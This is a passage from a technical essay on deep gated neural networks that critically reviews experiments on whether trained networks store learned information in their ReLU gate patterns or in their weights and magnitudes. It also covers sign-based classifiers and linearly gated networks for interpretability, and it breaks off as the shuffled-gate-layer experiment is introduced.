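Because a deep gated network (DGN) has separate weights for gates and values, researchers can keep one and relearn the other. In 2020, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used one to find out how well a new learner does if it inherits the gates of a trained network and has to learn everything else from scratch. The procedure has five steps:

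1. Train an ordinary ReLU network until it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.
2. Copy its weights into the gating network and freeze them.
3. Give the value network, which has the same shape, fresh random weights.
4. Feed each training example to both networks, so that the gating network supplies the value network's gates. Measure the error at the value network's output, and change only the value weights.
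5. Test on new examples with both networks running side by side.

Copying the gates means keeping the trained hidden layers and passing on only the ones and zeros they produce. The gating network needs the trained weights in those layers to compute a gate pattern for each new photograph.

### Four versions, one of them with soft gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared four versions of the DGN. In all of them, the value weights start at random and are trained. One version has fixed learned gates, as in the procedure above. Two have fixed random gates, from a gating network that keeps its random starting weights. These two differ in whether the value weights start as copies of the gating weights or are drawn independently. They scored almost the same, so the figures below are for the independent version only. In the fourth version, both networks start at random and train together.

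The random gates are the control. A value network with random gates has as many trainable weights as one with learned gates and trains on the same labels, so any improvement in accuracy with learned gates must come from what training did to the gating network.

The jointly trained version needs soft gates because its gating weights affect the output only through the gates, and they would get no gradient if the gates were hard. Fixed learned gates can be hard because they come from an ordinary network.

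For joint training, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used the sigmoid gate from the previous section with β = 4. A unit with a pre-activation of −0.5 in the gating network then has a gate of 0.12 instead of 0, so it passes on 12% of its value. For networks with one hidden layer, Fiat and colleagues had instead searched at random for better gates and swapped them in.

Soft gates can reduce accuracy by themselves. In *Deep Gated Networks*, the earlier version of the work, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a slightly different soft gate in an otherwise ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Test accuracy was 59% at β = 1, 68% at β = 4 and 72% at β = 16, compared with 71% for hard gates. Separating gates from values may therefore contribute little to a shortfall of a few points in the jointly trained version.

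### The results of 2020

The networks were small even for 2020. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 128 units. For CIFAR-10, they used two convolutional networks, each with four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units. Only one had global average pooling after the convolutions. Neither had skip connections, dropout or batch normalization (a standard rescaling of each layer's outputs).

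They trained each network with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using the best of three constant step sizes, and with Adam. All versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the differences are in how well they generalize. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column is the share of the gap between random gates and the ordinary ReLU network that learned gates recover:

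share = (learned − random) / (ReLU − random)

| Network and data | Optimizer | Random gates | Jointly trained soft gates | Learned gates | Ordinary ReLU | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Unpooled, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
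| Unpooled, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
| Pooled, CIFAR-10 | SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| Pooled, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

Learned gates beat random gates in every row. On the pooled network they bring a new learner to within 0.7 points of the original, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that "almost all useful information is stored in the gates". That conclusion fits the last two rows, but not the unpooled network trained with SGD. There, learned gates recover only half the gap and end up 4 points short of the ordinary network, while the spread between runs is below 1 point. On MNIST with SGD, the network with learned gates misclassifies about a third more digits than the ordinary one.

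Lakshminarayanan and Singh don't discuss why the share varies so much. Part of the reason may be that one optimizer trains the new value weights better than the other. On the unpooled network, switching from SGD to Adam raised accuracy by about 5 points for the ordinary network, 6 for random gates and 8 for learned gates. If SGD was bad at training a value network on inherited gates, the 51% is weak evidence about what those gates contained. But the gates in the Adam runs presumably also came from a better network, and the two effects can't be separated using the table.

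The exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network scored 77.43% on CIFAR-10. Lakshminarayanan and Singh use this figure in their argument that learned gates explain why ordinary networks beat the kernel.

Two details weaken the comparison. First, the jointly trained version also learns its gates, but it scored 77.12%, slightly below the kernel, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh leave it out of this part of the argument. Second, the 80.32% network is not an exact counterpart of the kernel, because the kernel's score comes from Arora and colleagues, whose own finite network reached 83.30%, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh note in their 2021 follow-up.

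### Gates frozen at six stages

A second experiment varies only how long the gating network has trained. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the pooled network for 60 passes through the data and saved a copy every 10 passes. They then froze the gates of each copy and trained new value weights for each set of frozen gates.

Accuracy was about 72% with gates from the first copy and rose with each later copy, reaching 79.43% with the last. The share recovered of the same gap as before rose from about 37% to 93%. I think this would be hard to explain if gates were only a convenient framework for the linear weights, because every value network had the same shape, labels and training.

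 Gates that carried nothing about the task would have given six similar scores.

In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) compared the timing of gate flips and weight updates, tracking both step by step in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and the ReLU layers of Transformers. Gate flips died down about three times earlier than weight updates. The researchers suggest that training first settles which units are on and then refines the weights within those patterns.

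The two findings are compatible, since gate flips can become rare and still improve accuracy. A few late flips could matter more than many early ones. Pérez-Corral and colleagues count how many gates change, whereas the six-stage experiment measures how well a new learner performs with the gates.

### What retraining can and can't establish

Step 4 of the procedure trains the value network on all the labels again. Suppose a task is so easy that a linear classifier solves it, and a trained network keeps every gate on for every input. A new learner that inherits those gates will reach full accuracy, although the gates are constant and contain no information. High accuracy after retraining is therefore not evidence by itself that the gates carry task information. The test needs the comparison with random gates, because a learner with random gates trains on the same labels.

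That comparison also limits the conclusion. Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. With Adam, random gates already provide 81% of the pooled network's accuracy above chance, and learned gates provide 99%. The evidence for learned information in the gates is this difference, about 13 points of test accuracy. A deep network with every gate permanently on, which is linear, reached only 39% in *Deep Gated Networks*. Much of the benefit of gating therefore seems to come from having gates that respond to the input, whether or not they are trained.

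Lakshminarayanan and Singh agree that random gates do well, as Fiat and colleagues had found in shallow networks, but base their argument on the further gain of more than 10 points from learned gates. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper called the gains marginal. That is reasonable for MNIST, where the whole gap is about 2 points, but not for the pooled CIFAR-10 network.

A harder problem is that the test discards the original value weights without examining them. Suppose the gates and the values both contained information about the task, and much of it overlapped. A new value network could then relearn the missing part from the labels, and the result would look the same as if the original values had contained none. Retraining shows only that the learned values can be replaced when 50,000 labelled photographs are available for training.

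Lippl and colleagues' results with few labelled digits suggest that this matters, because the outputs of the trained hidden units helped a new learner more than the gates alone did. The difference in parameters is one caveat. Another is that those networks had only one hidden layer, so the result may not hold for deep ones.

Every figure in the table is also consistent with the view that gates and values are learned together, because the frozen gates came from training both.

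The test also does not show what the original network relies on. Göring and colleagues write of their own classifier, which uses only the signs in a trained network, that "informative does not mean causal". Finding out what the original network relies on requires changing the signs or magnitudes inside it without retraining.

A smaller statistical problem is that Lakshminarayanan and Singh report the best test accuracy each run reached at any time. This raises the scores in every column, because it uses the test images to choose when to stop. It can't plausibly explain the 12-point difference between random and learned gates, but it could explain the differences of 0.4 and 0.6 points between learned gates and the ordinary pooled network. The difference between a recovered share of 95% and one of 100% may therefore not be meaningful.

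### Larger networks and later work

Another reviewer considered the experiments weak because they covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, and added CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Jointly trained DGNs with soft gates, this time with β = 10, came within about 3 points of the ordinary networks. These results show that separate networks can learn gates and values at a larger scale, but not that the gates of an already trained ResNet would be enough for a new learner.

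In the 2020 test, the value network received the photograph as well as the gates, so it could have extracted information from the photograph directly. The 2021 control removed this possibility by giving the value network a constant input, and accuracy hardly changed on either CIFAR dataset. The gates of a DGN can evidently carry everything the value network needs about a photograph. But the gates in this control trained together with value weights that had no other source of information, so training strongly favored informative gates, and gates copied from an ordinary ReLU network may carry less.

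No one seems to have published a repeat of the frozen-gate test on ImageNet or on language models, or an independent replication of the 2020 table. Studies from 2025 and 2026 address the question with other methods. *Make Haste Slowly* also takes gates from trained ReLU networks, but groups them into a few patterns and compares training curves. Göring and colleagues test many more architectures and datasets, but do not train new value weights on frozen gates.

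### The missing reverse test

The experiment that trains new values on trained gates could also be reversed, by freezing a trained network's value weights and training a new gating network from a random start. This should be informative too, but no one seems to have published a result for it.

The nearest thing is an experiment in *Deep Gated Networks*, where Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze random value weights and trained only the gates. The network reached 56% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary ReLU network of the same design reached 71%. (The introduction describes these gates as soft, and the notation for the experiment itself describes them as hard. They must have been soft if gradient descent trained them.)

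Lakshminarayanan and Singh connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a randomly initialized network contains a small sub-network that could learn the task well on its own. They argue that "the real lottery is in the gates". Choosing which random weights to switch on gets a network to an impressive 56%, but the opposite arrangement, with random gates and trained values, reached 65% on the very similar unpooled network with Adam. If anything, these two figures favour the linear weights, though soft gates are harder to train well and the designs differ by one layer.

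To separate the three views, the reverse test needs its own control. One learner would train new gates on value weights from a trained network, and the other on random value weights. Both would use the same type of soft gate, so any drop in performance from soft gating would affect them equally. The existing comparison between random and learned gates would be the other half of the experiment.

If nearly all the learned information is in the gates, trained values should give the new gates little or no advantage over random values. If most of it is in the linear weights, trained values should bring the learner close to the original network, and trained gates should add little in the other half. The pooled CIFAR-10 results are already evidence against that prediction about trained gates. If the information depends on gates and values that fit each other, inheriting either one should help, but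 neither should be enough alone.

The tests should also vary the amount of labelled data. A new learner trained on all 50,000 photographs can make up for much of what it didn't inherit, which makes the three predictions hard to tell apart. With only a few hundred, it would have to rely on whatever the inherited part contains.

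## Do trained networks depend on signs or on magnitudes?

Other researchers leave a trained network's weights alone and either read its gates or disturb its activity while it runs.

### Reading classes from gate patterns

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, recorded which units in a network's last hidden layer were on for each handwritten digit in MNIST. They classified the digits from these records alone with k-nearest neighbours, which finds the k most similar training examples and takes a majority vote. For a ReLU network, this made 158 errors on 10,000 test images, compared with 161 for the network itself. Records from the same layer of an untrained network showed no visible grouping by class.

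On harder datasets, Srivastava and colleagues used maxout networks, in which units compete in small groups and only the largest value in each group passes on. The binary record marks which units won. On CIFAR-10, kNN had an error of 11.4% with these records and 9.6% with the layer's output values. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 43.6% and 37.5%. The output values therefore held useful information that the records lost, and the gap in error was larger on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

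*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) compares gate patterns to hash codes, which are short codes that computers use to look up data. In trained networks, almost every training example had its own gate pattern, and examples of the same class had similar patterns. K-nearest-neighbour classification using these patterns was between 98.6% and 99.5% accurate for five convolutional networks trained on MNIST.

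Patterns can be unique to each example without being useful for classification. He and colleagues found that an untrained network also gave almost every MNIST image its own pattern, but these patterns were poor for classification. In a trained network, first-layer patterns were nearly unique but classified poorly, while last-layer patterns did about as well as those of the whole network.

This causes trouble for attempts to measure the information in gates directly. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) proves that, for a label Y, a layer's output T and the gate pattern Π up to that layer,

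I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T)

The first term on the right is the label information in the gate pattern. The second is the label information that the output values add within an activation region. The third is the label information in the gate pattern that cannot be recovered from the layer's output, because inputs from different regions can produce the same output.

Of these terms, only I(Y; Π) can be estimated directly, by counting how often each label occurs with each pattern. But if every example has its own pattern, each pattern occurs with only one label and seems to identify it perfectly. With ten equally common classes, the estimate is then log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, even for an untrained network. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* warns that standard corrections don't fix this. Classifying new examples, as kNN does, avoids the problem.

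### A nearest-neighbour classifier for signs

Göring and colleagues extended this approach beyond ReLU. They write each unit's output h as

h = S × M

where S is +1 or −1 and M is the magnitude |h|. The sign code is the list of all the signs. This works for SiLU, GELU and tanh (a smooth S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1), because each of them gives an output with the same sign as the pre-activation. An inactive ReLU unit outputs zero, which has no sign, so an appendix assigns it −1. The ReLU sign code is then the gate pattern with −1 in place of 0.

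For ReLU, however, the magnitude is the output itself, which is zero exactly when the unit is off. The magnitudes therefore contain the whole sign code, so we can't really remove the sign information while keeping the magnitudes.

The classifier, sign-kNN, uses only the signs in the last hidden layer. It labels an input by a vote among the 15 training examples whose signs differ least from the input's. Göring and colleagues first applied it to 353 networks with SiLU units trained on CIFAR-10. These were feedforward networks, ResNets and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. Sign-kNN was much less accurate than the network itself when the network was narrow or shallow, but the gap in accuracy fell below 3 percentage points once networks were wide and deep enough.

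They then trained 540 networks covering the same three architectures, four activation functions, three datasets and five training-set sizes. The accuracy of sign-kNN stayed close to that of the full network throughout. Neural collapse does not explain this result on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In neural collapse, prolonged training squeezes all examples of a class towards a single point, so almost any record of the layer would identify the class. But assigning each SVHN image to the nearest class average reached at most about 70% accuracy, while the networks reached about 80%, which shows that the classes had not collapsed.

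The relation with network size is less regular than Göring and colleagues suggest. In a check on SVHN, a network with eight layers of 256 units reached 81.7% accuracy, and sign-kNN reached about 81%. With eight layers of 1,024 units, the network reached 82.6%, but sign-kNN reached only 77% to 78%. The check compared test images with just 20,000 training examples, which may have affected the result.

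Similar accuracy also doesn't mean similar predictions, since two classifiers can make the same number of errors on different images.

### Flipping signs and replacing magnitudes

Sign-kNN can't show what the network itself relies on, so Göring and colleagues also tested two interventions on feedforward networks trained on SVHN and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Each intervention selects a random share of the units in every hidden layer.

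The first negates the outputs of the selected units and lets the effects spread through the rest of the network. Negating 20% of units reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, in both architectures and with all four activation functions.

The second replaces the magnitudes of the selected units with the absolute values of standard Gaussian noise. Göring and colleagues first run the undisturbed network and store every sign, then enforce these signs in every layer. With all magnitudes replaced, the ResNets remained 93–95% accurate. The feedforward networks lost about 2 points of accuracy with tanh, 32 with SiLU, 34 with GELU and 36 with ReLU.

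Göring and colleagues conclude that signs dominate the computation and that magnitudes are largely redundant. A summary table also lists vision transformers as causal evidence, but the interventions covered only feedforward networks and ResNets.

### Where the clean signs come from

The stored signs come from a run with the true magnitudes. In the introduction's network with biases, the first unit outputs 5 for the input (3, 1). Replacing that output with 0.3 would normally switch off the next unit, but the intervention keeps it on by using the stored sign.

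Göring and colleagues explain that they enforce the signs because noisy magnitudes would otherwise flip signs in later layers, and the intervention would disturb both signs and magnitudes. But this is also a reason to think that magnitudes matter, since the later signs depend on them.

Replacing every magnitude makes the problem worse. The last hidden layer then consists of stored signs multiplied by fresh random numbers, so nothing computed in the disturbed earlier layers can reach the output. The result shows only whether the output layer can classify from the last layer's signs, not whether earlier layers can do without magnitudes. That is still informative, because the output layer was trained on real magnitudes and isn't retrained on the random ones.

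This also casts doubt on Göring and colleagues' view that skip connections explain the ResNets' better results. Skip connections can't affect the output if the intervention also overwrites the last block's output. The better results may instead come from global average pooling, which ResNets use before the output layer and which evens out random magnitudes.

### How unequal the two disturbances are

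Sign errors can accumulate from layer to layer, whereas the second intervention removes the sign errors that noisy magnitudes would cause. A calculation for one layer suggests how much this matters. Suppose the layer's values are roughly Gaussian with an average of zero. If we negate 20% of them at random, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is about

1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6

If we instead keep all the signs and replace every magnitude with Gaussian noise, the measure is about 2/π, or 0.64. By this measure, the two interventions do almost the same damage within a layer, yet one leaves a tanh network close to its original accuracy and the other reduces it to chance. Much of that difference probably arises because only one kind of error can spread to later layers. A fairer comparison would let both spread, or disturb only the last layer.

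In a ReLU network, negation also differs from flipping a gate, because it never switches a unit on or off. If an active unit outputs 5, negation sends −5 to the next layer, while switching the unit off would send 0. ReLU never produces negative values, so the later layers never received them in training. Negating an inactive unit has no effect, because its output is zero.

Suppose a later unit adds up many small contributions from active units. Negating each contribution with probability 0.2 multiplies the expected sum by 0.6, while switching each off with the same probability multiplies it by 0.8. Negation also doubles the standard deviation of the sum, so the noise relative to the expected sum is about 2.7 times as large as when contributions are switched off. A network could therefore fail when 20% of its active outputs are negated but still work when 20% are switched off.

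Real gates also flip only where a unit's output is close to zero. Random negation affects large outputs as often as small ones, so part of its damage depends on the magnitudes it is supposed to exclude.

The second intervention is also hard to interpret for ReLU networks, because Göring and colleagues don't specify what happens to inactive units when it replaces their magnitudes. Taken literally, it multiplies an inactive unit's sign of −1 by a random positive number, so the unit outputs a negative number instead of zero. The gates would then no longer switch units off, and the 36-point loss could come from these artificial outputs. If inactive units stay at zero, the loss reflects the information that active units carry in their magnitudes.

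The explanation that Göring and colleagues give for the losses fits the literal reading better. They point to the part of an activation function φ that is the same for z and −z,

(φ(z) + φ(−z)) / 2

which a sign multiplied by an unrelated magnitude can't reproduce. At z = 1, this part is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and zero for tanh, the same order as the losses. The sizes match less well, since ReLU's value is more than twice SiLU's while its loss is only about 4 points larger. If inactive ReLU units had stayed at zero, their outputs would have kept the asymmetry between on and off, and the explanation wouldn't apply.

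### Pushing same-class codes apart

Göring and colleagues also changed the sign codes through training. For each input, they take soft versions of the gates in all hidden layers and scale the resulting vector g to length 1. They then train the network to minimize

classification loss + λ × average of (g · g′)²

where the average covers pairs of different inputs with the same label. If two inputs switch on four units each and share two of them, g · g′ is about 0.5 and the pair contributes 0.25. If they share none, it contributes almost nothing. The network can lower the second term by using different units for inputs of the same class.

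A network with eight layers of 1,024 SiLU units, trained on SVHN with a large penalty weight (λ = 500), still reached 97% accuracy on its training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. GELU and ReLU networks also fitted the training data and did much worse on the test data, while tanh networks were less affected. Among networks of different sizes trained without the penalty, test accuracy was higher when more of an image's nearest neighbours in sign code belonged to the same class as the image.

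A detail in an appendix links this result to path overlap. If two inputs each switch on half the units, their sign codes can be orthogonal, agreeing on half the units and differing on the rest, while a quarter of the units are on for both. When Göring and colleagues penalized the similarity of signs instead of gates in SiLU, GELU and ReLU networks, training either became unstable or left enough shared active units for some generalization to survive. The neural path kernel also counts shared active units, so a penalty that removes them should make inputs of the same class less similar under the kernel.

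This is good evidence that some form of sharing within classes helps generalization, but weaker evidence that the gates are what matters. The penalty changes the weights, so it changes the units' values as well as their gates, and Göring and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect other correlated properties. A useful control would make the magnitudes of same-class inputs differ more while keeping their gates similar.

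### Splitting a logit into signs and magnitudes

Göring and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why signs might be enough in wide networks. A logit is the score that a network gives to a class before choosing the highest-scoring one. For class c, it is

f_c(x) = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ(x) Mⱼ(x) + b_c

where j runs over the last hidden layer. Let μⱼ(s) be the average magnitude of unit j over inputs for which its sign is s. Of all values that depend only on the unit's sign, this average predicts the magnitude with the smallest mean squared error. Adding and subtracting it gives

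f_c(x) = [ Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c ] + [ Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ)) ]

The first bracket is the sign-only logit and the second is the magnitude residual. For ReLU, μⱼ(−1) is zero, so the sign-only logit replaces each active unit's output with its average when on, and inactive units add nothing.

A network's choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose three active ReLU units have average outputs of 2, 1 and 3, and their weights for class A minus those for class B are 1, 2 and −1. The sign-only difference, which uses the average outputs, is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which favours A. If the actual outputs are 1, 1 and 4, the full difference is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, which favours B. The residual, which is the full difference minus the sign-only difference, is −2, large enough to reverse the choice.

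The theorem limits how often such reversals happen. For each rival class, divide the size of the sign-only difference by the typical size of the residual, which is the square root of its mean square over inputs with the same sign code and prediction. Let Z be the smallest of these ratios for an input. A reversal requires a residual at least as large as the sign-only difference, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most 1/Z² for each rival. With C classes, the full and sign-only classifiers therefore disagree on at most a share of

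(C − 1) × average of 1/Z²

of inputs. With ten classes and Z equal to 10 for every input, the limit is 9%. At Z = 3 it reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

Width helps if most units make small contributions in favour of the same class. The sign-only difference then grows in proportion to the number of units, d. If the deviations from the average magnitudes are roughly independent, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only as √d. Z therefore grows as √d, so making a layer four times as wide doubles Z.

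Z grew more slowly than predicted. In feedforward SiLU networks with 12 hidden layers, increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 units should have multiplied Z by eight, but the median rose only from about 6 to about 10. One reason may be that the deviations aren't independent in wide layers. In networks of 512 or more units per layer trained on SVHN, the average correlation between deviations reached 0.6.

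Göring and colleagues attribute this correlation to units that are almost always on or almost always off. The sign of such a unit carries little information about the input. A unit that is always on can distinguish inputs only through its magnitude.

Depth matters too. With one hidden layer, Z stayed below 0.23 even at a width of 4,096, and on SVHN the two classifiers agreed on fewer than 35% of test images. With at least six layers of 64 units, they agreed on more than 90%. The measured agreement rates are better evidence than the theorem, because Göring and colleagues could only approximate Z. Computing it exactly requires many inputs with the same sign code, and in practice almost every input has its own.

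Z was only about 0.5 for tanh networks, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them, even though they were the most robust feedforward networks when their magnitudes were random. Z was also low for ResNets. The theorem therefore can't explain the two cases where the signs did best in the interventions. Even where it applies, it covers only the step from the last hidden layer to the output and takes that layer's signs as given.

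### Beyond small image classifiers

Göring and colleagues limit their claims to classification on small image datasets and leave regression, language models and larger networks to future work. In regression, where a network predicts a number, signs alone can't determine the output in general. The introduction's network with biases returns 9 for (3, 1) and 13 for (4, 1), although both inputs have the same sign code. Such differences don't change a classifier's answer as long as the same class keeps the highest score.

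Some evidence from language models agrees with the image results. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) replaced every number in a model's final hidden state with +1 or −1 according to its sign. Four models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters kept 56% to 94% of their top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the next token (a word or part of one) is among the five highest-scoring candidates. Shuffling the signs across positions reduced top-5 accuracy to zero.

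The comparison with shuffled signs makes the result look more surprising than it is. If the numbers in a vector are roughly Gaussian, replacing them with their signs leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original, whether or not training had any effect. Shuffling the signs reduces the similarity to about zero. A linear output layer should therefore work much better with the signs alone than with shuffled signs.

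In another experiment, Nalagatla and colleagues changed a word in the prompt so that the model lost the right answer. They then restored the original signs in one early layer but kept the altered magnitudes. Across eight models, this typically recovered 94–100% of the answer's lost probability. The design avoids one weakness of the image experiments because it doesn't enforce the signs in later layers. But the signs still come from a run on the original prompt, and restoring them also restores much of the vector's direction.

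Magnitudes also mattered in these models. When a word appeared in running text instead of alone, about 42% of the signs linked to its meaning changed, mostly where the magnitudes were small. The 800 largest numbers in the final state were enough to predict the next token at least as well as all the signs did.

Most of these signs belong to the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. No ReLU acts on this total, so its signs are not gates. Nalagatla and colleagues also examined the signs of the gate activations in the models' feedforward layers and found that they distinguished all 175 tested concepts, such as animals and emotions, better than chance. This shows that gate signs are informative in language models, but not that the models depend on them.

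Gated layers in recent language models also break the link between a unit's output sign and its gate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes such a unit as

a = σ(g) × u

where g and u are weighted sums of the same input with separate weights, and σ is SiLU or GELU. This resembles a GaLU unit with a smooth gate that can be much larger than 1. With SiLU, g = 3 and u = −2 give an output of about −5.7, while g = −3 and u = 2 give about −0.3. Both outputs are negative, but the gate is open in the first case and nearly closed in the second.

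*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines a unit whose strong outputs all had a positive g but were themselves positive about as often as negative. Recording only the output signs would split these cases into two groups, even though the gate was open in all of them. A test of what the gates contribute in such layers has to record g itself and change it separately from u.

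## Can the gates themselves be made readable?

If most of what a network has learned is in its gates, explaining the network means describing which inputs switch each gate on. This is straightforward for the first hidden layer. A first-layer gate is on when w·x + b is above zero, so the inputs that switch it on form a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. For photographs, this half-space contains every picture that matches a template of pixel weights well enough.

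Gates in later layers are harder to describe because their pre-activations depend on which earlier gates are on. In the worked network without biases, k₂ is on when h₁ is larger than h₂. If both first-layer units are on, k₂ is on when x₂ > 0. If only h₁ is on, k₂ is on too. So k₂ is on in the wedge where x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both positive, and the wedge's boundary bends at the origin. Further layers can add more bends.

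The set of inputs for which a whole path is active can even have gaps. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives an example of a ReLU network that takes one number as input and has a path that is active from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, but not in between. Each activation region is convex and so has no gaps, but a path can be active in many regions, because the gates that aren't on the path can be on or off.

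### A gating network without ReLUs

In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and Singh proposed the deep linearly gated network (DLGN) to remove this complication. Like a deep gated network (DGN), it has separate weights for gates and values, but its gating network contains no ReLUs. With gating weights W and value weights U, layer l of the two networks computes

gating network: η_l = W_l η_(l−1), with η₀ = x

value network: h_l = 1{η_l > 0} × (U_l h_(l−1))

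where the gates multiply the value network's pre-activations one by one. A last linear step turns the final h into the output.

Because nothing non-linear happens between the gating layers, their matrices multiply into one:

η_l = (W_l … W₂W₁) x

Each unit's gate depends on a single weighted sum of the input coordinates, however deep the unit is, so the gate is on in a half-space. A path is active only where all its gates are on. This region is the intersection of one half-space per hidden layer, so it is convex and has no gaps.

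As in the DGN, training requires soft gates. With β = 10, a pre-activation of 0.1 gives a gate value of 0.73 instead of 1, so the boundaries between on and off are somewhat blurred.

If we keep the gating weights from the worked network but leave out its ReLUs, the first-layer pre-activations are still x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The second layer adds and subtracts them, which gives 2x₁ and 2x₂. The gate of k₂ is now on wherever x₂ > 0, which is a half-plane instead of a wedge.

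Suppose the value network receives only the constant 1, with a weight of 1 to each of h₁ and h₂, and has the same later weights as the worked network. It has four paths:

| Path | Where it is active | Path value | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ → k₁ | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ → k₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ > 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| h₂ → k₁ | x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ > 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
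| h₂ → k₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ > 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | | | 2 | 0 | −1 |

This network is easy to explain. It returns −1 for (−1, 2) because the point lies only in the region of the path h₁ → k₂.

In a larger network, each gate is still simple, but the output is complicated because it sums the values of all active paths. Four hidden layers of 20 units have only 80 half-spaces but 160,000 paths, whose regions overlap. A single half-space can also be hard to interpret. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, its template can have up to 3,072 pixel weights, and a person still has to work out what pattern the template responds to.

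### What linear gates cost in accuracy

Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained DLGNs from scratch, based on the VGG-16 and ResNet-110 architectures. The table gives their test accuracies in percent. In both gated networks, the value network receives a constant input.

| Network and data | Ordinary ReLU | DGN | DLGN | DLGN accuracy ÷ ReLU accuracy | DLGN errors ÷ ReLU errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
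| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 92.9% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 87.8 | 93.4% | 2.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 83.8% | 1.4 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 86.2% | 1.4 |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe the DLGN as recovering over 83.5% of state-of-the-art performance. This figure is the lowest of the four accuracy ratios, but it still makes the drop in performance look smaller than it is. On CIFAR-10, where the ratio is about 93%, the DLGN makes twice as many errors as the ReLU network. VGG-16 and ResNet-110 date from 2014 and 2015, so they were no longer state of the art in 2021.

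An accuracy ratio also includes accuracy that much weaker models can reach. In *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) trained a purely linear version of VGG-16 that reached 37.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. By the same measure, this linear network would "recover" 40% of the ReLU network's performance.

Most of the DLGN's drop in accuracy comes from removing the ReLUs from the gating network, not from separating gates and values. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the DGN is 2.9 points below the ordinary network, and the DLGN is another 9 points below the DGN. Lakshminarayanan and Singh acknowledge this and call for more work on what the ReLUs in the gating network do. The bent boundaries that make ordinary gates hard to read seem to help classify photographs.

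Still, 87% is high for a network whose gates are all half-spaces. Combining the half-spaces along paths seems important. In another experiment, Lakshminarayanan and Singh compared an ensemble of 16 one-layer ReLU networks with a version of the VGG-16 DLGN that computes each layer of gates from the image in a single linear step. Both have many simple gates, but the ensemble only adds up their effects, while the DLGN multiplies gates along paths. The DLGN was about 10 points more accurate.

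In 2022, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding max pooling to the gating network. The VGG-16 version reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on CIFAR-100, within 1.5 and 4.3 points of the ordinary network. But max pooling is non-linear, so the gates of this version are no longer half-spaces. A network with max pooling and no gates reached 88.3% and 61.8%, slightly more than the purely linear DLGN.

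Later results with purely linear gating networks are similar. For ResNet-110, Lorik and colleagues report that the DLGN reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94% and 73% for the ReLU network. In a small network with five convolutional layers of 26 filters, the DLGN reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10 test images and the ReLU network 72.2%. The ReLU network may have overfitted, since it reached 96.3% on its training images, compared with 85.3% for the DLGN.

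### Shuffled gate layers and a constant input

According to the path view, the value network should still work without the photograph and with its gate layers in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested both predictions in 2021 on a network with four convolutional layers, whose gate layers can be arranged in 24 orders.

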